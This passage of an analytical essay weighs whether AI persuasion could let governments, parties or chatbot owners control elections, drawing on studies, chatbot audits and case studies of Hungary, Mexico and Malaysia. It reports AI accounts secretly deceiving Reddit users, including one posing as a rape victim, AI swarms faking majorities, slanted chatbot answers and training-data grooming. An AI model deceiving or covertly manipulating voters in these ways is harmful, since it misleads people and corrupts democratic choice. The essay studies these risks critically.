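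Voters who do reply may hear that they shouldn't trust the chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversations changed fewer minds when the researchers first told participants that the AI was biased against their party. In a real election, parties would have good reason to give their supporters this warning, and it would be true of any chatbot that a rival party had openly sent.

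Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Groups affiliated with the Republicans, the president's party, ran 90% of the advertisements. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 of them (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Spending had reached $137 million by 21 October, and more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had made them (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

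Spending on all political advertising for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so AI advertisements still accounted for less than 3% of the total. Their growth also started from a small base of roughly $60,000 in 2024. A video made with AI can't answer a viewer, so it lacks the advantage that chatbots had over fixed messages in experiments.

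Tadepalli thinks the election results are evidence against a large effect from AI persuasion. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, they lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because polls miss for many reasons, including misjudging who will turn out, and a miss of four points could easily hide a gain of half a point for the Republicans. If an advertisement persuaded voters in September, the October polls would also have picked up the change, so comparing those polls with the result would not reveal it. The comparison does rule out a very large late swing towards the party that used AI most, which is roughly what some of the more alarming forecasts had implied. A month after the vote, nobody seems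 to have published a direct measurement of how many votes AI persuasion changed.

### Reach, persuasion and fading

A rough calculation shows what such a measurement would be looking for. The effect of a persuader on an election depends on how many voters it reaches, how many of those change their vote, and how much of the change lasts until they vote:

Net shift = (share of voters reached × shift among them × part left on polling day) − rival's effect

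In 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le built a fuller framework of this kind that accounts for how hard it is to reach voters as well as to persuade them. The two cases below use illustrative inputs and leave out the rival.

| Illustrative case | Voters reached | Shift among them | Part left on polling day | Net shift | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot | 3% | 5 points | One third | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |
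| Everyday assistant | 50% | 1 point | All of it | 0.5 points | 1 point |

The margin moves by twice the net shift because when a voter switches parties, one side loses a vote and the other gains one. Someone who votes instead of staying home moves it by only one vote. In an electorate of a million, the campaign chatbot wins over 500 people and moves the margin by 1,000 votes, while the everyday assistant wins over 5,000 and moves it by 10,000.

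The chatbot is five times as persuasive as the assistant with each person it reaches, but its overall effect is a tenth as large. Making it more persuasive wouldn't help much. Even if it permanently changed the votes of 30% of the people who talked to it, it would gain only 0.9 points, because it reaches only 3% of voters.

None of these inputs measures votes, but they aren't arbitrary. The assumed reach of 3% is somewhat higher than the campaign's 1.7% reply rate. The assumption that a third of the effect remains matches what Hackenburg and colleagues found a month after their conversations. The assistant's assumed effect of one point is the size of Kalla's stealth effect on a policy question, which probably overstates its effect on votes. If only one in five people who changed their minds about the policy also changed party, the net shift would fall to 0.1 points. Assuming that the whole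 effect lasts also means assuming that the assistant keeps repeating its case until polling day.

The net shift is one side's effect minus its rival's. In the first case, an opposing campaign with an equally good chatbot and as many phone numbers would reduce the net shift to zero. In the second, a rival whose assistant gained 0.3 points would leave a net shift of 0.2 points.

The cost of reaching people also explains why AI hasn't made persuasion cheap. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and Le (2025) that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, a campaign with $10 million to spend would persuade 100,000 voters by traditional methods and between about 133,000 and 208,000 with AI. That saving is useful but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages,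 because most of the money still goes on getting voters' attention.

### Tipping one race and winning every race

Very small shifts sometimes decide elections. In Italy in 2006, Berlusconi would have closed the gap if roughly 12,500 people, or 0.033% of voters, had switched to him. If the other side had no chatbot of its own, the campaign chatbot's net shift of 0.05 points would have been enough, with some 6,500 votes to spare.

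A controller needs much more than this to hollow out elections, because it has to win even when the race isn't close. Suppose two parties are evenly matched over the long run, and each party's vote share varies from election to election with a standard deviation of three points, as governments do well or badly. Suppose also that the governing party gains the same amount from persuasion every time. Its chances of winning would then be as follows.

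| Steady gain from persuasion | Chance of winning one election | Chance of winning five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| 0.05 points | 51% | 3% |
| 0.5 points | 57% | 6% |
| 2 points | 75% | 23% |
| 6 points | 98% | 89% |

A gain of half a point changes the winner in about one election in fifteen. That would be a serious injustice to the losing party, and in a close year it could decide who runs a country. But a government with that advantage would still lose after a bad term, and would have to govern with that in mind. Elections begin to look hollow only near the bottom of the table. To gain six points while reaching half of all voters, an assistant would have to change the votes of 12 in every 100 people it reached, even if the effect didn't fade and no rival assistant worked against it.

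The half-point gain changes more results where the vote varies less between elections. If the standard deviation were one point instead of three, the governing party would win 69% of elections and five in a row about 16% of the time. The gain also has more effect if the controller can choose where to use it. In a parliament elected by district, an adviser who knew which 20 seats would be close could concentrate on those, though opponents would usually know too.

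These calculations treat elections as independent, but the result of one can affect the next. A party that wins, even narrowly, has several years to rewrite the electoral law or buy up television stations, as Fidesz did after 2010. AI could therefore start a longer period of control by tipping a single election. The party's later victories would then depend on these older methods, which courts and observers at least know how to recognise.

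### Why the effects might be missing

Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people had greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and the widely predicted disaster did not happen. In their view, politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than anything AI produced.

Their main reason is that mass persuasion has always been hard. They cite a 2017 review by Kalla and David Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections. The review found an average effect of zero, as did nine new experiments the pair ran. Another team removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.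 Many voters form a party loyalty early in life and judge new information by it. Messages that do persuade them usually fit something they already want or believe.

That record is a good guide to what happens when a campaign adds one more message to a crowded contest, but a poorer guide to the effects of conversation, which most of those experiments did not test. Simon and Altay also wrote in July 2025, before the contests in which AI beat champion debaters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in surveys of 19,145 people that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But the typical advertisement has so little effect that a method several times as effective can still achieve little.

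Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic systems, so it doesn't cover countries whose governments have already silenced their critics.

Tadepalli also cites the poor results of foreign influence campaigns. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is fair evidence that access to a good model doesn't produce an audience, but the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one would have tried harder to avoid detection.

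An unauthorised experiment on Reddit shows that AI can persuade people covertly outside the laboratory under the right conditions. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports that the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored many of them to each user's likely age, sex, ethnicity and politics, which the AI inferred from earlier posts. The forum's members learned of the experiment only when the moderators told them in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

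In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reports that the accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of the forum's human users. Linch compares this with OpenAI's own test of the same model, GPT-4o, in which contractors who rated its written arguments placed it at about the 78th percentile. The live accounts could do things that an ethical laboratory would forbid. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

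Linch reasonably concludes that experiments may understate what a dishonest persuader can do. But the forum didn't have the obstacle that made the campaign chatbots fail, because everyone who posted there had asked strangers to change their mind, which few voters do before an election.

Even with the Reddit result, Linch's best guess is that AI systems are currently somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include winning attention and building relationships as well as arguing. Linch gives more weight to the scarcity of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, with moderate uncertainty. That is a better reading than Tadepalli's flat "no" on whether laboratory persuasion carries over. The third premise, that AI can move enough voters outside the laboratory, has support if "enough" means the handful of votes that decide a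 very close race. No evidence so far shows an effect large enough to keep a bad government in office.

Effects of the likely size are hard to detect, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. In a simple comparison of two groups, a researcher would need about 157,000 voters per group, all willing to say how they had voted, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in vote share. Detecting the campaign chatbot's 0.05-point change would take nearly 16 million per group. Simon and Altay describe one experiment on something like that scale, which tested an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million American voters and found small effects on turnout. Few academics can afford to repeat it. A company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users could run a larger test on them and wouldn't have to publish the result.

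## Whether one side could hold the persuasive advantage

The companies that make persuasive AI models sell them to almost anyone. If a governing party uses one to defend its record, the opposition can buy the same model the next day and use it on the same voters. The two efforts might then largely cancel out, as rival advertising already partly does. When both parties in a national race advertise heavily on television and radio, each offsets much of the other's effect, and both keep advertising for fear of losing ground.

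If the two sides' persuasion reliably cancels out, no controller can hold an advantage for long, and the fourth premise fails. This cancelling out depends on both sides having equal access to the technology and equal reach, and on voters hearing both sides.

Equal access is the easiest condition to meet, because developers such as Meta and DeepSeek release some models for anyone to download and run. A government couldn't easily keep those models from its opponents. Equal reach is harder, because a party with a free model still needs an audience. Republican groups ran most of the AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, although nothing stopped the Democrats from making as many. Unequal reach also matters more as persuasion improves. If each side's persuader gains half a point, a party that reaches 10% more voters ends up 0.05 points ahead, but that lead grows to two points if each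 persuader gains 20.

A less obvious problem arises when voters hear only one side. Suppose half of all voters talk only to the government's persuasive AI and half only to the opposition's. The effects might cancel out in the national total, but no voter would have heard a reply to the case put to them, and the balance would last only as long as the two audiences stayed the same size.

Parties are also competing to influence chatbots they don't own. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, on how voters use chatbots to look up candidates and issues. Any campaign can publish material for chatbots to find, so this contest could stay fairly even if the chatbots' owners treat both sides' material alike.

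### What rivals would do with cheap persuasion

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how political leaders would use cheap persuasion if they expected a rival to have it too. The model starts with a single ruling group, or elite. In each period, events determine which of two policies the elite wants, but it can enact that policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can first pay to shift public opinion, at a cost that rises disproportionately with the size of the shift, and opinion then stays where the elite left it.

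An elite in this position never pushes opinion further from an even split, because it doesn't know which policy it will want next and an evenly divided public is the cheapest to tip either way. If 90% of voters favoured low tariffs, an elite that suddenly needed high ones would have to change the minds of 40% of the public, whereas from an even split it would have to change almost nobody's. Kunievsky proves that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift towards an even split. The paper calls this polarization, but uses the term only for divided opinion, not for hostility between the two halves.

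The second version has two elites that want opposite policies and take turns in power. An even split now has a drawback, because the rival can tip it just as cheaply. The elite in power may therefore push opinion so far to one side that the rival won't find it worth reversing, a position Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". If moving opinion by a share x of the public costs kx², and getting one's way on a policy is worth H, the largest shift worth paying for is

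Δ = √(H/k)

Support above 50% plus Δ is therefore safe during the rival's next turn. To see what cheaper persuasion changes, suppose that 60% of the public already supports what the elite in power wants and that H is 1. Assume also that the elite has an even chance of wanting the same policy next time and values next period's benefits at 90% of today's. The first three rows below follow from Kunievsky's two-period model, and the last extends it to elites with unequal costs.

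| Cost of persuasion (k) | Largest shift the rival would pay for | Safe level of support | Best move from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High for both (100) | 10 points | 60% | Stay, since support is already safe |
| Medium for both (25) | 20 points | 70% | Raise support to 70% |
| Low for both (4) | 50 points | 100% | Stay, and let the rival reverse it |
| Low for the elite in power (4), medium for the rival (25) | 20 points | 70% | Raise support to 70%, for a sixth of the price |

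When both elites can persuade cheaply, neither can lock in public opinion, because the other will reverse any shift. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, low costs bring opinion back to an even split. If only the elite in power can persuade cheaply, it can lock in opinion at low cost. The model supports the argument that the two sides' persuasion cancels out, but only because Kunievsky assumes that both elites face the same costs.

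The model's other assumptions matter as much. Only the elite in power can move opinion, so the opposition can't respond until its turn in office. Kunievsky justifies this by the greater influence that rulers have, but the assumption leaves out most of what happens in an election campaign. Power also changes hands on a fixed schedule regardless of public opinion, so persuasion can help an elite get its policies adopted but can't help it win elections. Finally, the model assumes that opinion doesn't change between turns, whereas the effects in the AI experiments mostly faded within months. If most of a shift fades before the rival takes office, creating either an even split or a lock isn't worth the effort.

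In scenario C, a private owner steers elections while parties alternate. The single-elite result suggests that an owner whose preferences changed between elections would benefit from evenly matched parties, because a slight slant could then decide the winner. A governing party in scenario B would instead want the largest margin it could get.

### Governments that lean on AI companies

A government can gain a persuasive advantage by influencing the answers that everyone's models give. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated a reply stating that some experts had described policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. A minister publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law, and about a week later his ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models to the public. It dropped that demand within the month, but companies had already seen that an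 answer like Gemini's could get them into trouble.

Governments are also large customers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't cover the assistants the public uses, but a company that wants the contracts may find it simpler to train one model for everybody. Hungary's government similarly used state advertising to reward newspapers without giving them orders.

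A government can influence AI models without any contact with the companies that make them. Models learn from enormous collections of text, and a government that controls its country's press helps write much of the text in the national language. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Waight and colleagues that found Chinese state-coordinated media in the text used for training. Further training on that material made openly available models more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. State-aligned groups have also flooded websites with material meant for chatbots to pick up, a practice often called LLM grooming. An opposition with no newspapers couldn't match this influence by buying a better model.

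Slanted training data works best where the press is already under control, so it mostly extends scenario A to chatbots and fits poorly with scenario B, in which the press remains free. Pressure on AI companies fits scenario B better, because it can coexist with critical newspapers and a company that gives in has little reason to announce it. But the known cases so far concern offensive answers and government purchasing, and they don't show a government using assistants to win votes.

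### Owners of assistants that voters consult

The owner of a popular assistant doesn't have to compete for voters' attention, because people bring the assistant their questions. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. Of those, 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). In April, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 63% of respondents weren't comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate.

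British use looks higher. Robinson reports in *A Scottish Post* that in the week before the May 2026 elections, one in five adults said they had used a chatbot or AI search to find information about the elections, up from around 13% in 2024. The British figure may be higher largely because it includes AI search. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that 60% of Americans report reading AI-generated summaries of search results, so many people may get political answers from AI without thinking of it as asking a chatbot.

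If only the 8% count, an owner would have to change the votes of 75% of them to gain six points nationally, which is roughly where elections began to look hollow in the earlier calculation. They would all have to use that owner's assistant, too. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that ChatGPT is the most widely used, by 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini. Competition between companies offers less protection than it seems to, because a neutral assistant takes some users away from a slanted one but doesn't cancel its effect on the rest. Cancelling that effect would require another owner to slant answers the other way.

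Even a small share of voters can matter in a small race. Several voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) relied on chatbots for lower offices, which get little news coverage. One man in West Virginia spent several hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. It said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. A chatbot's owner who wanted a particular law passed might care more about these offices than about the presidency.

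Audits of chatbots have mostly checked whether they get the facts of voting right, and the results vary widely. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in its first round of tests. A second round in early 2026 found no errors, though answers were often incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, describes a study of seven chatbots that October in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, though Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. NPR also tested five chatbots itself and got four to list candidates to vote for.

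The think tank Demos tested five services before the Scottish election in May 2026 and rated only 55.6% of their answers fully accurate, according to Robinson. Differences in the questions and in what counted as an error probably explain much of the variation between these audits. The mistakes Demos found included a made-up candidate and expenses scandal, Local Government Lawyer reports. A false scandal could hurt a campaign, but scattered errors don't give anyone control.

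One side might hold the persuasive advantage if chatbots consistently slanted toward it. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the national privacy regulator tested whether chatbots matched voters to the right parties. The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025). Other parties hardly appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. Anyone controlling the chatbots would be unlikely to favour both of these parties. Both then lost seats, and the centrist D66, which the chatbots had barely mentioned, won the most votes, so even this severe slant evidently didn't decide the result.

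It is unsettled whether American AI assistants favour one side. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* (Hsu) reports that MIT researchers studying the assistants' answers think it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. Audits can also go out of date quickly. A study of 16 million chatbot answers from the 2024 campaign, described by Fortune (2025), found that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted over time. Some slants may have mundane causes. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates.

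Slanted answers can shift people's views, at least on subjects they know little about. In a 2025 experiment led by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot about obscure policies and how to divide a city's budget. Some chatbots had a liberal or conservative bias, and members of both parties moved towards the chatbot's side. Kalla may have found only a tiny effect from eight weeks of stealth persuasion because that chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas Fisher's participants had to discuss the assigned subjects.

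An honest assistant can affect people's choices too. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Those who used a nonpartisan AI guide chose candidates closer to their own policy views than those who used whatever source they preferred. This benefit suggests that a trusted guide could also lead voters away from their own views, though the experiment didn't test a slanted one.

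An owner who crudely slanted a chatbot's answers would probably get caught. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed almost at once, and its developer blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A slant confined to a few obscure elections would be much harder to spot, especially since companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models.

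This route comes closest to scenario C, because the owner needs no party or government and can influence people who never see a political advertisement. An owner already has the capacity to do this, but too few people ask assistants about elections for an owner to choose national winners, except in very close races. That could change quickly if people began to ask assistants about politics as readily as about other subjects.

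### Fake accounts and false majorities

People can also change their minds because they think everyone else has. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how one operator could create that impression by running thousands of AI agents, each with its own social media account, personality and memory. The agents would join existing communities, reply in the local slang, test different messages and keep using whichever worked. Older automated accounts were detectable because they posted similar things at similar times, but these agents would vary what they posted and when.

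A reader has good reason to believe twenty strangers who separately complain that the local hospital has got worse. But if one operator runs all twenty accounts, the reader has heard from a single source and has no way to know it. Faking majority support could also help a government without changing anyone's opinion of it. Mexican politicians stayed in the PRI because they thought it unbeatable, and an opposition that appears to have little support online may likewise struggle to recruit candidates.

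Most of this is projection. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues acknowledge that Russia's 2016 Twitter operation had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They think the operation was limited by its reliance on human labour and blunt messages, and that AI would remove those limits. But AI wouldn't necessarily help such an operation reach more people.

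The October 2026 paper on Africa, by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, reports no clear evidence that anyone runs fully autonomous swarms at scale. It sets out four levels of automation. At the first level, people use AI to write posts, and at the second, they direct several distinct fake personas. At the third, agents adapt a campaign with little supervision, and at the fourth, swarms revise their own goals. The African cases involve people using AI as a tool, or older networks that AI could make cheaper to run.

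| Country | Observed | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | A pro-government network on X used AI | |
| Uganda | Government-linked accounts posed as ordinary users around the 2021 election, and the government blocked Facebook after it suspended them | |
| Ethiopia | The government organised a "media army" alongside paid activists, and pro-government accounts spread AI-made images, video and music about access to the Red Sea | AI agents take over more of the writing, testing and targeting |
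| Mali | The army, armed groups and foreign governments run competing networks, and many journalists censor themselves or fear censorship | Swarms pose as citizen journalists and inflame the conflict |

The direct reach of any such campaign is limited for now. Only 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was still the most widely used source of news in the 38 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed. But the people who are online include journalists, officials and religious leaders, who may repeat a false consensus on the radio or in person, where nobody can inspect the accounts it came from. Models write less well in many African languages, which hinders propagandists, but software for detecting fake accounts also works less well in those languages.

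Rival swarms might cancel each other out in a country like Mali, where several sides already run networks, but people would then see several false majorities and have little idea what their neighbours really thought. Uganda's government could block the platform that removed its accounts, an advantage no opposition could buy. The Ugandan and Ethiopian governments also restrict the press, so these cases are closer to scenario A with newer tools than to scenario B.

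In a country with a free press, a swarm could serve a governing party or a private owner, but only if the platform cooperated or was too careless to remove it. Musk controls both X and Grok, so one person can already set the rules for a large social network and for an assistant that answers questions about what happens on it. The fourth premise is most plausible for someone in that position. If a party buys a better model, its rivals will probably buy one too, but they can't buy control over which accounts a platform removes or how an assistant answers.

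## Why controlled elections are still lost

Even a controller with an advantage that no rival could match would have to keep winning elections after setbacks such as a recession or a quarrel among its allies. Governments with friendly television and favourable electoral rules have the same problem, and some have lost elections. Their defeats are the best test of the fifth premise, that control survives bad government and organised opposition.

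| | Mexico, 2000 | Malaysia, 2018 | Hungary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in power | 71 | 61 | 16 |
| Ruling party's vote | 36% | About 34% | 39% |
| Winner's vote | 43% | About 46% | 53% |
| Economy around the vote | Growing by about 5% a year | Growing by about 5% a year | Almost stagnant |
| Best-known defector | Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, who left in 1987 and came third in 2000 | Mahathir Mohamad, who left in 2016 and won | Péter Magyar, who left in 2024 and won |
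| Opposition | Divided | United except for the Islamist party PAS | Most smaller parties stood aside |

These three cases were chosen because the government lost, so they can't show how often such governments lose. Before losing, the PRI had won twelve presidential elections, and Malaysia's ruling coalition and its predecessor had won thirteen general elections. The cases can show which pressures finally beat these governments, and whether a persuasive AI would have relieved those pressures.

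### Three defeats

By 2000 Mexico's PRI had lost much of its hold on power. The economy shrank by about 6% in 1995 after the currency collapsed, and a 1996 reform put an independent institute in charge of elections and divided public money and airtime more evenly. Vicente Fox's victory is therefore better evidence of what happens once a party has given up its advantages than of whether captured television can keep it in power.

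Malaysia is a harder test because companies tied to the ruling parties owned the main newspapers and private television channels, and in 2013 the opposition had won 51% of the vote but only 40% of the seats. Prime Minister Najib Razak's government redrew the districts in March 2018, passed a law against "fake news" in April, and lost the election in May. Voters were angry about 1MDB, a state investment fund from which American prosecutors alleged Najib's associates had taken about $4.5 billion, and about a 6% tax on goods and services that his government had introduced in 2015.

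In Hungary the government still firmly controlled the media. ODIHR, which observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, measured news coverage in the last weeks of the campaign. Its *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that the government and Fidesz together received about 65% of airtime on the public channel M1, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. Magyar's party, Tisza, received 29%, most of it negative. On the private channel TV2 the split was 72% to 26%. Parliament had removed the limits on campaign spending in June 2025, and the election commission dismissed most complaints about the ruling party's misuse of public office. Yet the observers judged voting sound in 99% of the polling stations they visited, and nearly all the counts too.

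Fidesz's vote share fell by more than 15 points from 2022. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in the final count, according to ECPS's *Explaining Hungary’s Paradox*. Dividing the seats in proportion to the list vote would have given it 109, so the rules that had added 40 seats to Fidesz's total in 2014 now added 32 to Tisza's. Rules like these favor whichever party comes first. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele 2026) describes how Magyar spent two years touring the small rural districts where votes counted most, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day.

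To tie the list vote, Orbán would have needed about 7.3% of all voters to switch from Tisza to Fidesz, in addition to any voters his television stations had already won over. The strong controller in the earlier worked example could move six points, which would not have been enough.

### Fidesz's AI videos

Hungary is the only one of the three where the losing side campaigned heavily with AI. Meta and Google had stopped carrying political advertising in the EU, so Fidesz turned to networks of supporters, fake accounts and many short videos, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era*. One AI video on the party's official Facebook page showed a small girl asking about her father, followed by his execution, apparently in Ukraine. Another, on the prime minister's page, showed an AI-generated Péter Magyar taking a late-night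 call from the president of the European Commission. Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026) reported that Magyar's side mostly did without such material.

The videos reached people. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 1,000 adults taken about three weeks before the vote. Of those surveyed, 73% had come across AI-generated content on social media and 37% said manipulated content had fooled them at some point. But 90% thought such material entirely unacceptable in politics, which the paper gives as one reason it didn't work better.

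I doubt that can carry much weight on its own → people can dislike a method and still respond to it.

Someone fooled by a video may also never have found out. Nobody has measured how the videos affected the vote, and Fidesz might have done worse without them. The result is evidence against the idea that a flood of AI videos can rescue an unpopular government. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of conversations with AI, because the videos were one-way messages.

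AI also made smears easier to deflect. When someone released a photograph of a hotel bed and hinted at a sex tape of Magyar, his supporters spread AI-made pictures of Orbán in bed with Vladimir Putin. No tape appeared, and Scheppele thinks nobody could have told a real one from the fakes.

### Wages and prices

Average consumer prices in Hungary were about 35% higher in 2023 than in 2021, according to official figures. The political scientist Hanna Folsz told Gultasli in *Dr. Folsz* that Fidesz's media kept praising the government's achievements while people could see they were able to buy less. In her account, the propaganda lost credibility as a result, and Hungarians looked for other sources of news.

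An AI persuader couldn't convince pensioners that bread costs less than they pay for it, but it might change whom they blame for the price, because they can't observe who is responsible directly. In Guriev and Treisman's model, this uncertainty makes it possible for an incompetent ruler to stay in power. Opinions about the wider economy also change easily. In Gallup's polling, Republicans' confidence in the American economy jumped within days of Donald Trump's victory in November 2016, before he took office.

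Orbán tried to shift the blame to the EU and Ukraine. The Lowy Institute argues that after sixteen years his story differed too much from what voters were experiencing. But a similar story had worked in April 2022, when Fidesz won 54% of the vote. Folsz takes that election as proof that hardship is not enough to defeat a government without a credible alternative. Timing probably helped Orbán too, since annual inflation was still below 10% that month and did not pass 25% until the following January.

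Mexico and Malaysia further complicate the economic explanation, because both economies were growing well when their governments lost. Malaysians were angry about a particular tax, and it was clear who had imposed it. So direct experience protects voters well when a government is plainly responsible, but less well when failures are slow or complicated, where a patient and well-informed persuader could influence them most.

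### Insiders who leave

Magyar was a loyal member of Orbán's system until 2024. Zimelis (2026), in *Beating Orbán from the Inside*, sees insiders who defect as a weakness of every authoritarian project. Mahathir had been Malaysia's prime minister for 22 years before he came back, at 92, to defeat his old party. Such insiders know how the system works, and voters who would never trust the traditional opposition may listen to them.

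Persuasion is poorly suited to keeping an autocrat's allies loyal. They belong to the informed minority who can judge him for themselves, and they stay because of money, fear and the expectation that he will win. *How to Break an Autocrat's Coalition*, an essay in the October 2026 *Journal of Democracy*, therefore recommends making it harder to stand by an autocrat and easier to leave.

AI could influence who people expect to win. Folsz found that fear of losing a job or a state contract kept many Hungarians out of opposition politics. Folsz also found that this fear eased once Tisza had led in the polls for a long time, because a government that loses office can't carry out its threats. Thousands of fake accounts that made the government look popular might have prolonged that fear, but they would have had to outweigh the polls and the growing crowds at Magyar's rallies, which people could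 see for themselves.

If software did the work of editors and campaign staff, a government might also need fewer insiders, leaving fewer people in a position to defect. But it would still need the police. *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State* (Madlovics and Magyar, 2026; the second author is a sociologist, not the party leader) argues that Orbán gave up power because he couldn't count on the security forces to put down the protests that would have followed if he had refused. Police hadn't enforced his ban on the 2025 Pride march against the huge crowd that turned up, and a bonus worth six months' pay just before the election evidently did little for their loyalty. We can only guess what he would have done with a more loyal force, but a chatbot can't provide the pay or obedience that the argument is about.

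### Keeping opponents apart

Four established Hungarian parties, among them the Socialists and the Greens, ran no national lists, to avoid splitting the vote against Fidesz. Mexico's opposition parties never united in this way, but voters can unite behind one challenger themselves if they can see who is ahead. Fox and Cárdenas both stayed in the race, and Fox won partly because some voters on the left preferred a conservative to another six years of the PRI.

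AI may help an incumbent most by splitting the opposition vote. Moving a supporter of the main challenger to a smaller opposition party shifts the margin half as much as converting her to the incumbent, but she has to change her mind much less, because she can go on disliking the government. A persuader could remind left-wing voters, accurately, that the challenger is a conservative who has avoided the subject of gay rights. In a system of single-member districts, dividing the opposition this way could win the incumbent many seats.

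Folsz, in *How Civil Society Defeated Orbán*, gives much of the credit for the Hungarian opposition's victory to the "Tisza Islands", more than 2,500 loosely connected local groups that held discussions in person, did charity work and supplied the campaign's volunteers. The groups had at most 50 members each, so together they included at most about 125,000 people, or 1.5% of the electorate. But members talked to their neighbours, and they could choose how visible to be, which protected them from reprisals. Folsz adds that such organising works best where elections are unfair but winnable, and less well under bans, fraud or harsh repression.

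### Linkage, leverage and organisational power

Levitsky and Way's 2010 book gives a more general explanation of why some of these regimes fall, based on three factors. Linkage is the density of a country's ties to the United States and the EU through trade, travel, education, media and personal contacts. Leverage is how vulnerable the government is to Western pressure, which depends on the country's size, its economy and whether another power will help it. Organisational power is the reach and cohesion of the state and the ruling party.

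In this theory, a regime with high linkage tends to democratise even if its party is strong, because its abuses are noticed abroad and have consequences, and many people at home stand to lose from isolation. Where linkage is low, organisational power matters most, and a government with a disciplined party and police usually survives. If its organisation is weak, the outcome depends on leverage. Such governments tend to fall under strong outside pressure, though their successors often rule in much the same way, but they may survive if the pressure is weak.

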